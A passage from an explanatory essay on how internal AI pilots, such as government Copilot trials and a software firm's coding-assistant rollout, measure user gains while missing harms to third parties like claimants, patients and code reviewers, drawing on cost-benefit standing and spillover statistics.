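# Harms to third parties in internal AI pilots: whom the metrics leave out and how to count them

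## What internal AI pilots measure

An internal pilot is a limited trial in which an organisation uses an AI system in its own work before deciding whether to adopt it, extend it to more staff or release it to customers. A hospital might give some clinicians a tool that drafts letters, a software company might give a few engineering teams a coding assistant, and an AI developer might let its employees work with a new model for some weeks before anyone outside can. A pilot's users are the people who operate the system. An affected third party is a person or organisation that is affected by the pilot but neither uses the system nor decides on it, such as the patient who receives the letter or the business that runs the software. Organisations mostly judge their pilots by how much time users save and how much they like the tool. But a pilot can also harm patients, benefit claimants, outside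 companies or the volunteers who maintain shared software, and there is no obvious way to find those harms by surveying users.

Governments publish fairly full accounts of their AI pilots, so the public sector is an easy place to see how a pilot works. Many of these accounts cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Excel. It uses a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text) to draft emails, summarise meetings and search a user's files.

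### The parts of a pilot

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, describes a usual sequence in which developers test the system itself, a small group tries it internally, a larger pilot follows, and the system is then fully rolled out. Evaluators report after each interim stage so that managers can decide whether to continue. People loosely call both of the middle stages "pilots".

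Volunteers for a trial tend to be people who already like the technology. Participants in the Australian government's Copilot trial nominated themselves, and the Digital Transformation Agency, which coordinated the trial, acknowledged this as a source of selection bias. A more reliable method is to randomise who gets access, when they get it, or who is encouraged to use a tool that is open to everyone. The people who go without form a comparison group, and evaluators use their results to estimate what would have happened to the users without the AI system. A baseline measurement, taken before the trial starts, partly serves the same purpose.

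Evaluators choose which outcomes a pilot records. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* examined staff productivity, efficiency, process improvements and outcomes for employees. Pilots typically last a few months, which is long enough for habits to settle but too short to capture consequences that take a year to appear.

A pilot can lead to a rollout much larger than the trial. More than 30,000 staff in 90 organisations of the National Health Service (NHS) tried Copilot, and a government press release of October 2025, *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*, put the potential saving at 43 minutes per person per day. In June 2026, NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* cited the same trial as part of the case for giving Copilot to 505,000 staff. The 2025 release bases its case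 for spending on users' time. It projects savings of 83,333 hours a month from note-taking across more than a million online meetings, equal to five minutes a meeting. Ministers predicted that the time saved would improve patient care, but the release reports no patient outcomes. Horton (2025), in *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*, reported that the tax authority, HMRC, was also rolling out Copilot, with an initial 32,000 licences, after a pilot that projected savings of two million hours a year.

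### User metrics, third-party metrics and externalities

A user metric is a measure taken from or about users, such as time saved, satisfaction or output. A third-party metric measures what happens to affected third parties, such as errors in their cases or unpaid work the pilot passes to them. A caseworker's opinion of how well claimants are doing is still a user metric, because it comes from the user.

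Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on someone outside the decision or transaction that caused it, as factory smoke does. Suppose a caseworker saves ten minutes by having an AI system draft a letter, but the letter contains a mistake that takes the claimant an afternoon to fix. The pilot's results include the ten minutes saved but not the claimant's afternoon. They also leave out benefits to third parties. If the caseworker uses the ten minutes to clear a backlog, someone outside the pilot gets a decision sooner.

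The UK guidance includes a hypothetical case with a third-party metric that is easy to misread. A department uses an AI system to flag grant applications that may be fraudulent. Officers with the system reject 10% of about 20,000 applications, while officers without it reject 5% of a similar number. To check whether the extra rejections harm honest applicants, the evaluators compare the share of rejected applications that the department later reinstates on appeal. The share is the same in both groups. According to the guidance, this suggests that the extra rejections did not harm legitimate applicants.

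But the officers with the system rejected 2,000 applications and the others rejected 1,000. If appeals overturn one rejection in twenty in each group, the officers with the system wrongly rejected 100 applicants and the others 50. That is twice as many people harmed at the same rate per rejection, not counting those who had a good case but never appealed. A rate per application would have shown the difference.

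### The Department for Work and Pensions trial

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits and runs the Jobcentres where claimants look for work. It trialled Copilot from October 2024 to March 2025, and DWP (2026) said the evaluation was meant to inform "future decisions on investment, training, and policy" on AI. DWP gave 3,549 licences, first come, first served, to volunteers and to staff nominated by colleagues. All users worked in central offices, in areas such as policy, finance and digital services. Frontline staff, including those in Jobcentres, had no access.

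For the full evaluation, DWP (2026) invited every licence holder to take a survey in February 2025 and received 1,716 replies, a response rate of 48%. In March its analysts surveyed a random sample of staff without licences, matched to the users' mix of grades and business areas. Of 9,300 people invited, 2,535 replied (27%). The analysts also interviewed 19 users.

They had three outcomes, and all of them came from what respondents reported about themselves:

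- Task efficiency covered time on eight routine tasks, such as writing an email or searching for information. Respondents picked a time band and the analysts counted its lower end, so "15 to 30 minutes" became 15.
- Job satisfaction was a rating from 1 to 7.
- Quality of work was a rating on the same scale of how satisfied respondents were with their own output. Nobody who received the work scored it.

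The analysts then compared users with non-users by regression. In simplified form, the equation for each outcome is

outcome = α + β × licence + γ × controls + error

where "licence" is 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user, the controls are things like grade, age and type of job, and β is the estimated effect of Copilot. They estimated the three equations jointly, a technique with the name Seemingly Unrelated Regression, because a person whose job satisfaction is unexpectedly high may also rate their own work unexpectedly highly. Copilot came out at plus 0.56 points on job satisfaction, plus 0.49 on quality, and 19 minutes saved a day.

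Nearly half of the headline 19-minute estimate depends on one control variable, respondents' interest in AI. With no controls, the estimate was 10 minutes, and adding grade, gender, age, job and health barely changed it. Adding interest in AI raised it to 19. The analysts explain this by saying that keen staff spend longer on these tasks to begin with, so a raw comparison hides part of the time Copilot saves them. That may well be right, but users reported their earlier interest only after they had started using Copilot, and the analysts concede that the experience could have influenced the answers.

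The headline figure looks like an average per task, although DWP presents it as a saving per day. The estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 minutes for searching, and their mean is 19.4.

DWP's analysts acknowledge the other weaknesses. The licences were not allocated at random, there was no baseline, and every outcome was self-reported. People with good experiences may have been more likely to reply, and some may have given more favourable answers in the hope of keeping their licence. The analysts think self-selection could have led them to overestimate the benefits.

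No outcome in the evaluation concerns benefit claimants. The analysts chose eleven statistical tests in advance, covering the three outcomes and the time staff spent on routine tasks. The evaluation comes closest to claimants in its theory of change, a sketch made before the trial of how the tool was likely to have its effects. The sketch lists a risk of inappropriate decisions where people check Copilot's output too little, but the analysts did not measure that risk. The 2,535 non-users served as a comparison group, and the published results do not report how their colleagues' use of Copilot affected them. Some interviewees wondered whether documents made with Copilot would be accessible to colleagues with other needs.

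This is defensible because the trial gave an office assistant to head-office staff and, as Markson (2026) pointed out in *Copilot trial*, Copilot made no decisions, so any effect on claimants was indirect. But policy and finance work does eventually affect them. In April 2025, just after the trial, DWP also gave all its staff a free version of Copilot without access to departmental data. The evaluation did not cover that version.

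### Two other government trials

DWP was also one of twelve organisations in a larger trial, which gave 20,000 officials Copilot licences for the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) defined value as efficiency, task completion rates and user satisfaction. The trial had 7,115 survey replies and no comparison group. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but this figure is not comparable with DWP's because the analysts used the midpoint of each time band, while DWP's used the bottom. The analysts could not establish how users spent the time they saved.

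The Department for Business and Trade had only 1,000 licences, about 30% of which it gave to randomly selected staff. It did more to check what users told it. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), users kept a diary of tasks for a week. The analysts counted time as lost when a user threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because Copilot was available. By this count, Copilot saved 1.3 hours on drafting a document and lost 0.6 hours on scheduling. In eleven observed sessions, an analyst scored the work without knowing who had used Copilot. Users summarised reports better than non-users and took under 13 minutes, compared with more than 41, but they were slower and less accurate at data analysis in Excel. The department rightly treats these scores as supplementary because there were so few sessions.

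It found no robust evidence that the time savings raised productivity, though it had collected little data on this. Six colleagues in the department who had no licences also answered its questions about spillovers, meaning the tool's effects on people who did not have it, and they had noticed no gain in productivity around them. None of the three trials went further than this in asking about effects on other people.

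### What the user metrics are good for

Staff time costs money, and an organisation about to buy thousands of licences needs to know whether anyone will use them. User metrics are an inexpensive way to find out. They also help managers see where a tool is worth having. The diaries at the Department for Business and Trade recorded drafting and scheduling separately, and neurodiverse staff there were more satisfied with Copilot than their colleagues. Savings also differ by occupation. Markson (2025), in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, reports that more than 1,000 government technologists who tried AI coding assistants saved an average of 56 minutes a day. Users are often the first to see a tool's mistakes, and 22% of the diarists had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact.

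Better trial design can make these numbers more trustworthy. HMRC later allocated 3,000 licences at random and adjusted its estimate for uneven use and survey-response bias. Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* reports a saving of about 60 minutes a week. Over a five-day week, DWP's figure would be 95 minutes and the cross-government figure 130. We would expect such a gap if enthusiasm had inflated the earlier results, although differences in staff and tasks may explain some of it. Random allocation improves the estimate of what users gain but does not measure effects on anyone else.

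The pilots could certainly affect people other than the staff using Copilot. According to Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report*, officials in the cross-government trial used it to handle customer interactions, including queries to Companies House, the register of British companies, and advice for jobseekers. Microsoft published an anecdote from a DWP work coach about helping one customer, which is hard to reconcile with DWP's statement that Jobcentre staff had no access in its own trial. A human resources participant told the Government Digital Service that mistakes in grievance cases "could lead to reputational risks". Those risks fall on the department, but the employee who brought the grievance presumably has more at stake. NHS England expects staff to use Copilot for patients' letters and to help discharge patients from hospital. The Department for Business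 and Trade did look for effects on its users' colleagues. But none of the three government evaluations asked the jobseeker or the aggrieved employee how things had gone for them, or tried to find out who outside the departments was affected.

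## Which people count as affected third parties

An affected third party is a person or organisation that is better or worse off than it would have been without the pilot, does not operate the AI system, and has no say in whether the pilot goes ahead or on what terms.

It is easy to confuse the groups of people around a pilot. Suppose a hospital tries out an AI tool that listens to consultations and writes the notes:

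| Group | Example | Affected third party? |
|---|---|---|
| User | The doctor who switches the tool on and edits the note | No, because she operates it |
| Buyer of the system | The managers who chose the tool and pay for it | No, because they decide on the pilot |
| Paying customer of the organisation | An insurer that pays the hospital according to what the note says | Yes, if the payment changes |
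| Colleague who receives the user's work | A pharmacist who works from the note | Yes, if the note makes the work easier or harder |
| Person a decision is about | The patient, whose referral depends on the note | Yes |
| Bystander | The patient's sister, whose remarks the microphone picks up | Yes |
| General public | Local people who wait for appointments | Yes, if the pilot changes the wait |

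Most of the confusion over who counts as a third party comes from the word "customer." The hospital is the tool vendor's customer and decides on the pilot, while the insurer is the hospital's customer and may not know about it.

The definition leaves out the doctor because user metrics already cover her, and the managers because they can weigh the downsides for themselves before they agree to anything. But one person can belong to several groups. The doctor may also be a patient at the hospital, and another doctor may use the tool to write notes about her, so it is best to apply the definition to one effect at a time. She counts as a user when the tool saves her time at work, and as a third party when it causes a mistake in her own medical record.

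### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Researchers who study the design of computer systems make a similar distinction. A group at the University of Washington has developed value sensitive design since the mid-1990s as a method for designing technology with regard to what people consider important, such as privacy or health. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, define direct stakeholders as those who "interact directly with the computer system or its output". Indirect stakeholders are all other people and organisations that the system's use affects. Their example is computerised medical records, which designers often built around insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, with too little regard for patients' privacy.

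One of their case studies shows how an evaluation can include both groups. Researchers covered an office window with a large screen showing a live view of the same scene, a public plaza with a fountain, and tested whether the screen benefited office workers as much as the real window did. The people walking through the plaza were indirect stakeholders, since they did not know they were on someone's screen. The researchers surveyed 750 of them, interviewed another 30, and asked the office workers some of the same questions. Men in the plaza were more likely to object to the display of people's images than men who had watched the screen, while women's views showed no such difference. Asking only the office workers would therefore have underestimated the men's objections.

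*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) gives a later definition, in which direct stakeholders are people who interact with the technology itself. It drops the earlier wording about output, which matters for AI systems that write text. A pharmacist who reads an AI-written note is a direct stakeholder under the old wording but an indirect one under the new. The new wording is closer to the definition of an affected third party, but the two still differ over people in charge. A manager who approves the tool and never opens it would be an indirect stakeholder but is not an affected third party.

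Friedman and colleagues ask designers to justify which groups they include and which they leave out. They mention a phone app for bus passengers, for which this kind of analysis identified the drivers as a group to consider. In a study of an app that lets parents monitor teenagers, participants first imagined being a parent who used the app, and then a parent whose child was friends with a monitored teenager. The second role is easy to overlook because it doesn't involve using the app.

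They also warn that indirect effects can be widespread and diffuse, which makes it hard to identify the people whom a system affects significantly. Almost any pilot affects many people very slightly, so somebody has to decide where to stop counting. Economists have argued for forty years about how to do that.

### Standing

Cost-benefit analysis adds up the gains and losses from a project, usually in money, to see whether the total is positive. A person has standing if the analyst includes their gains and losses in the sum. In symbols,

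net benefit = Σ sᵢ × (gainᵢ − lossᵢ)

where i runs over everyone the project affects, and sᵢ is 1 for a person with standing and 0 for a person without it.

The choice of whom to count can determine whether a pilot shows a net benefit or a net loss. Suppose a hospital's AI tool saves £100,000 of staff time, but patients spend £60,000 worth of their time correcting mistakes and family doctors outside the hospital do £50,000 worth of extra work. The pilot is worth £100,000 if only the hospital is counted and £40,000 if patients are counted too. It loses £10,000 if the family doctors are also counted.

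The term comes from law, where, as Zerbe explains in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, a person must have standing before a court in order to bring a suit. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, brought it into economics. They complained that analysts paid too little attention to whose benefits they were counting, and listed foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals as problem cases. They also pointed out that standing can take several forms:

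- People can take part in the decision.
- The analyst can count their preferences, if they have meaningful ones.
- The analyst can count their welfare, if they cannot express a preference.
- Someone they did not choose can represent them.

Whittington and MacRae did not think that every problem of standing had a solution, but they wanted analysts to be more explicit about it.

Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, was more hopeful. He argued that cost-benefit analysis is useful only if people broadly accept its underlying value assumptions, and that those assumptions have implications for whose preferences count. An analyst could then work out the answer in particular cases instead of starting a new moral argument each time. Dobes, in *Defining Regional “Standing” for Cost–Benefit Analysis in Federated Countries*, reviews the debate and reports that Trumbull's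 approach ignored national borders. Whittington and MacRae replied that this was unworkable, because without a boundary an analyst would have to count costs and benefits without limit.

That objection is fair in practice but seems weaker in principle. An evaluator can accept that anyone might count and still stop where the effects become too small or uncertain to measure. Stopping there reflects the evaluator's limited budget and does not imply that people further out have no claim.

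In *Does benefit cost analysis stand alone?*, Zerbe (1991) argued instead that questions of standing are questions of legal rights. Dobes illustrates the consequence with an American factory whose toxic emissions drift into Canada. On a strict reading, if the Canadians cannot sue in an American court, an American analysis leaves out the harm to them. This rule is clear, but it would work badly for many AI pilots. For example, a volunteer who maintains free software and spends weekends sorting through faulty AI-written bug reports from a company's pilot probably has no legal claim against the company, so an analysis that followed the rule would not count the volunteer's time. Dobes also describes an intermediate position, in which foreigners get standing where a treaty covers the matter or where there is an accepted ethical reason to include them.

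### Where, who and what

Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022) found in *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* that most government agencies still offered only permissive or vague guidance on standing. The paper splits the problem into three questions, all of which apply to AI pilots.

"Where" concerns the boundary of the jurisdiction, which can be part of a country, a whole country or something larger. A hospital could set the boundary at its own patients, the health service or the nation. For a software company, even a national boundary may be too narrow, since the volunteers who maintain the code it relies on could live anywhere.

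The question of "who" is which people inside the boundary count. Boardman and colleagues give the example of undocumented residents. In a pilot at a benefits office, a similar question would arise about claimants the office suspects of fraud.

Finally, "what" concerns which of a person's preferences count. Boardman and colleagues mention preferences for harmfully addictive goods and preferences that express moral sentiments. For example, a patient might get an accurate note and suffer no breach of privacy, but think it wrong for a machine to listen to a consultation. The patient clearly has standing, but it is much less clear whether that objection should be counted alongside lost time and medical errors.

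In practice, the organisation that pays for the analysis often settles these questions. Dobes observes that most consultants, at least in Australia, use only the definition of standing that their clients prefer. Internal pilots are especially prone to this problem because the organisation running the trial usually evaluates it too.

A company might answer that it is not a government and has no duty to add up the welfare of society. The University of Queensland textbook chapter *Standing and Perspective in CBA* deals with this by separating standing from perspective. An analysis from an investor's perspective covers only the money flowing into and out of the business. A business can legitimately want that figure, but it doesn't measure the project's value to everyone. Whittington (2025), in *Designing a national benefit–cost analysis system*, recommends doing both a financial and a social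 analysis, because a project can pass the first test and fail the second. Investors may then go ahead even though the project is against the public interest, and the government should look at why it fails the social test.

### Hard cases

Whether someone is an affected third party depends on who bears an effect, who operates the system and who decides. These are questions of fact, while standing is partly a question of values. The textbook chapter does not fully separate the two. It argues that residents of both Moreton Bay and Brisbane should have standing because a new hospital in Moreton Bay would relieve pressure on hospitals in Brisbane. But it denies standing to a car thief's wish to steal cars, even though a crackdown on car theft would affect him.

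A code reviewer can be an affected third party even though she works for the firm running the pilot. If some engineers try an AI coding assistant and produce twice as much code, a colleague who neither uses the tool nor chose it has to check the extra code. Even if she uses the assistant for her own code, the extra reviewing is still a third-party effect because it comes from other people's use. Her standing is fairly clear, but it is harder to work out who bears the burden. If she reviews the extra code in working hours, the firm bears the cost through her wages, and a careful firm will want to know about it. If she does it unpaid in the evening, the extra work is an externality that falls on her.

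**A patient in the room while an AI takes notes.** The patient is an affected third party because the doctor operates the tool, even though the patient arguably interacts with it by being recorded. Asking for consent does not change this, because a patient who can refuse to have one consultation recorded still has no say over whether the hospital runs the pilot, how it checks the notes or when it stops. The patient's standing is also hardly in doubt under any of the theories. The sister in the next chair is in a similar position to the people in the plaza, and quite likely nobody asked for her consent.

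**A person not yet born** can be an affected third party. Suppose the tool leaves a drug reaction out of a pregnant woman's notes, and her child is born with an injury after the pilot has ended. Whether a fetus has standing is one of Whittington and MacRae's problem cases, but the evaluator need not resolve it here because a living child bears the injury. To count such injuries, the evaluator needs to keep checking for harm after the pilot ends.

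The definition also covers people born generations later if the pilot affects them, but someone has to judge how much weight to give their losses. The textbook chapter notes that distant effects often come out small because analysts discount them, giving a harm less weight the later it occurs. At a constant rate of 3.5% a year, £1,000 of harm fifty years from now counts as about £180 today. Choosing the rate is partly an ethical decision, so no pilot can determine it by measurement. The issue may never come up in a trial of an office assistant.

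A competitor that loses customers because a firm's pilot improved its product meets all three conditions, so it is an affected third party. Whether its loss should reduce the pilot's net benefit depends on whose gains and losses the analysis counts. Dobes gives the example of a town that builds a sports stadium. The extra profits of the town's hotels are a gain for the town, but for the nation they may be money that visitors would have spent in another town. The competitor's lost sales are often a transfer of this kind, with a matching gain elsewhere, which is why economists treat them differently from a physical injury.

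Dobes also cites the point that benefits, strictly speaking, go to populations and not to abstract entities such as regions. The same presumably holds for companies and other organisations. A loss to the competitor is a loss to its owners, staff or suppliers, so an evaluator who counts both the company and those people will count the same loss twice.

**An attacker who loses an opportunity.** Suppose an AI system finds a security flaw during a pilot and the company fixes it. A criminal gang that had planned to use the flaw to extort money no longer can. The gang is worse off, does not operate the system and did not decide on the pilot, so it meets the definition of an affected third party. This is less absurd than it sounds, because a party can meet the definition without its losses deserving any weight.

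Economists have disagreed about whether to count offenders' gains. *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?* (Miceli, 2021) traces the dispute to Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated crime as an externality and subtracted the offender's gain from the victim's loss. George Stigler objected that there was no evidence that society valued the pleasure anyone took in murder or arson. Lewin and Trumbull later argued that calling an act criminal already means judging that it has no social value. David Friedman answered that analysts who begin by sorting people into the deserving and the undeserving have assumed the moral conclusions they were supposed to reach.

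Miceli thinks Friedman has a point, because the law decides who is the offender and who is the victim, and laws can be unjust. His main example is civil disobedience. Suppose dissidents were using a flaw in a government's censorship software to read the news. Few would want to ignore their loss when the flaw is fixed just because they were breaking the law. It seems right to give the extortion gang's lost income no weight, since counting it would make every security improvement look less valuable in proportion to what criminals hoped to earn. But that is a moral judgement, and the evaluator should record it as one.

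### How often developers involve the people they affect

All of this assumes that organisations try to find out whom their systems affect. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) examined what happens in practice through a survey of 130 people who work on AI systems and interviews with ten of them. Most survey questions were about one system that each respondent had worked on. About 65% of these systems were for internal use, either at the respondent's own organisation or at a customer's. The survey covered development in general, not only pilots.

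Of the 130, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people in its development. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. By comparison, 58% had involved typical end-users.

The 11% and the 32% overlap only partly. The paper's percentages imply that 42 respondents expected an effect on non-users and that six of those 42 had involved affected non-users. Another eight had involved them without having said that they expected an effect. For the public, 37 respondents expected an effect and three of them had involved the public, as had two of the other 93. So about one in seven respondents who expected an effect on non-users had involved them, and about one in twelve who expected an effect on the public had involved the public.

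Kallina and colleagues tested whether respondents were more likely to involve a group when they expected to affect it. They found no significant difference and concluded that involvement was independent of expected effect, but with numbers this small, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Involvement was rare either way, though somewhat more common where respondents expected an effect (14% against 9% for non-users, and 8% against 2% for the public).

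The sample also limits what one can infer about the industry. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest through their own online networks. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so they selected people with related skills, such as coding, and screened them with questions about their experience. Of the respondents, 82% were male, 84% lived in Europe, and a quarter had worked on AI for less than a year. The survey was openly about stakeholder involvement, which may have attracted people who care about it. If so, involvement is probably even rarer among practitioners in general.

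The 32% figure also reflects only respondents' beliefs. Some of the 68% who did not say that their system affected non-users had probably not thought of the pharmacist or the patient's sister.

Judging by the interviews, developers who notice such people may still leave them out for commercial reasons. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests. One had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group and reported them to managers, who were concerned only about the bad press.

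## Why gains to users do not reveal losses to others

A pilot can miss harm to third parties even if nobody wants to hide it. The organisation has its users' email addresses and usage logs, so it surveys users and counts what they do. It would have to find the patients, claimants or outside developers whom the tool affects, and it often has no list of them.

### How harm escapes a pilot

A trial's sample usually consists of its users, sometimes with a comparison group of colleagues. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which Microsoft and 66 large firms randomised access to Copilot for six months. Licences were scarce, and the median worker had only one close colleague with access. Such limited access suits a study of individual habits, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a whole department starts sending AI-drafted documents to people who have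 to read them.

Evaluators tend to choose outcomes that are easy to measure, and most of those concern the user. A caseworker knows how long a letter took to write, but the only evidence of whether the claimant understood it may be in complaint or appeal files that another team keeps.

Gains also tend to come before losses. The caseworker saves time at once, but the claimant may not lose money until six months later, after a three-month pilot has ended.

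Even when someone notices harm, it can be hard to trace to the tool. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace chatbot for mental health support. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database supplies their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply based on a crisis plan. The employee was only briefly stressed but ends up with a formal report on file. Each organisation involved can generally see and control only its own components, so perhaps nobody can work out which component caused the problem.

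The people who run a pilot often benefit if it goes well. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an analysis of a randomised experiment with more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, came from Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Random allocation makes it harder to inflate an estimate, but a sponsor can still choose what to estimate. A manager who argued for buying a tool and a user who wants to keep it have a similar interest in the result. The people who might report a loss usually have no say in the survey questions.

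### The two parts of the total effect

Suppose an evaluator could observe every affected person both with the pilot and without it. If Y is some outcome, such as hours gained or lost, then

total effect = Σ over users [Yᵢ(pilot) − Yᵢ(no pilot)] + Σ over everyone else [Yⱼ(pilot) − Yⱼ(no pilot)]

A user metric estimates only the total effect on users, however large the survey or careful the regression. A large gain to users may even be a reason to expect a loss elsewhere, because engineers who produce more code give their reviewers more to read.

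Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (Hu, Li and Wager, 2021) defines the two parts of the total effect in a randomised trial. The average direct effect is the change in a person's own outcome when they get the tool and everyone else's access stays the same. The average indirect effect is the change that one person's access causes in everyone else's outcomes, summed across them and then averaged over the people who got the tool.

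Hu and colleagues prove that if a trial gives each person access independently at random, the sum of the direct and indirect effects is the rate at which the average outcome changes as everyone's chance of access rises. This rate is roughly what a manager needs to know before buying a few more licences. The direct effect alone would equal this rate only if the indirect effect were zero. The theorem concerns small increases, so it does not justify a forecast for expanding access from a tenth of staff to all of them.

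### When the comparison group loses out

Spillovers can also distort the estimate for users. Suppose some engineers get an AI coding assistant, and an evaluator compares each of them with a colleague who does not. The assistant helps each user finish 10 more code changes a month, but each colleague finishes 4 fewer because reviewing the extra code takes time. The comparison adds the colleague's loss to the user's gain, so a larger loss makes the assistant look better. Here the evaluator measures a gain of 10 − (−4) = 14 changes per user, but the true gain is 10 per user and only 6 for each user and colleague combined.

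The size and direction of the error depend on who bears the spillover:

| Situation | Users | Comparison group | People outside the trial | Measured gap | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group loses | +10 | −4 | 0 | 14 | 6 |
| Outsiders lose instead | +10 | 0 | −4 | 10 | 6 |
| Comparison group benefits | +10 | +4 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| Users burden each other too | +6 | −4 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
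| Everyone in the trial loses | −2 | −6 | 0 | 4 | −8 |

If the loss falls on outsiders such as patients, the estimate for users is correct but omits the harm. If everyone in the trial loses but the comparison group loses more, a harmful tool appears to help. Michael Sobel showed in a 2006 paper that this can happen, according to *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026). Sobel studied an American experiment that offered residents of poor neighbourhoods in five cities help with moving. According to *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015), he thought it implausible that the offers affected only the people who received them, since many participants probably knew each other.

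Randomisation makes the groups similar at the start, but it cannot stop one group from affecting the other afterwards. A baseline does not solve this problem either. Evaluators who have one often use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the comparison group's change over time from the users' change. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) proves that, under an adapted version of the method's usual assumption, the result is the effect on the treated minus the spillover on the untreated, which in the example is again 14. An evaluator can separate the two by making extra assumptions, for example about who is exposed to the spillover, or by running an experiment designed to detect it.

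*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports one such experiment, which tested a programme to help unemployed young people find work in 235 local labour markets in France. After eight months, those assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those not assigned. But the gains did not last, and they seem to have come partly from jobs that would otherwise have gone to job seekers outside the programme. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit. An ordinary comparison of the two groups at eight months would have made it look successful.

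### A firm that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose software other businesses use to support their customers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the product. The rollout was company-wide rather than a limited trial, but the company judged it as many organisations judge their pilots, by what users produced.

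The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. This is a staggered difference-in-differences design. Their preferred regression is

log(pull requests) = developer effect + month effect + β × AI use + error

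The developer effect accounts for lasting differences between developers, and the month effect accounts for anything that affected the whole company at once. β is the average change when a developer uses AI. The paper also estimates how output grew as developers gained experience with the tools.

Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own adoption and use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the researchers cannot tell how much of it came from AI.

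The company's official measure of success, merged pull requests, did not show what happened to code review. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mostly by automating. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

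"Load" here is the number of pull requests divided by the number of reviewers. Because humans looked at a smaller share of the pull requests, the number each reviewer looked at probably rose to about 1.6 times its earlier level (3.1 × 68/89 ÷ 1.5). The remaining effect was less human scrutiny, which could matter more to the businesses that rely on the software than to the reviewers.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. But by their estimate, the number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, and a customer whose service breaks cares about the number of faults. Counting reverts also misses defects nobody has found yet. He and colleagues say they cannot rule out a loss of quality. Their data, from code repositories, tool logs and staff records, included nothing from the company's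 customers.

The paper gives other caveats. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much, and estimates of the average effect of adoption range from about 14% to 42% depending on the method. Pull requests measure activity, which is only part of productivity. The company was close to a best case, with unlimited spending on AI tools and plenty of new code to work on. Even at this company, it was hard to tell who had used AI. Of the 113 developers who never used it according to the tool logs, 36 had written at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored.

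The problem of the 14 could also affect this design. Developers who had not adopted AI may still have had to review code from those who had. If this cut into their own output, the comparison overstates what adopters gained. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) shows that a conventional design of this kind does not separate the effect of a person's own treatment from spillovers. He and colleagues report that output also rose among the developers who were not yet using AI in early 2026. That makes a large loss to them unlikely, though they might have produced more without any extra reviewing.

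Evidence of such a loss comes from open-source software, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) found that after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot came out, experienced core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. Most of the overall gain came from less experienced contributors. An evaluation that used the core developers as its comparison group would have counted their lost output as a benefit of the tool.

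### The case for measuring users alone

No organisation can measure everything, and there is a respectable argument for measuring only the effects on users. It depends on pilots being small and reversible, serious harm coming back to the organisation, and later checks catching the rest.

A three-month trial with 200 users can affect only a limited number of people, and the organisation can end it by withdrawing the licences. Any effect on others may be too small to detect in that time, so a survey of patients could cost a lot and find nothing. It seems sensible to learn quickly whether the tool helps staff at all, and to study wider effects only if it does.

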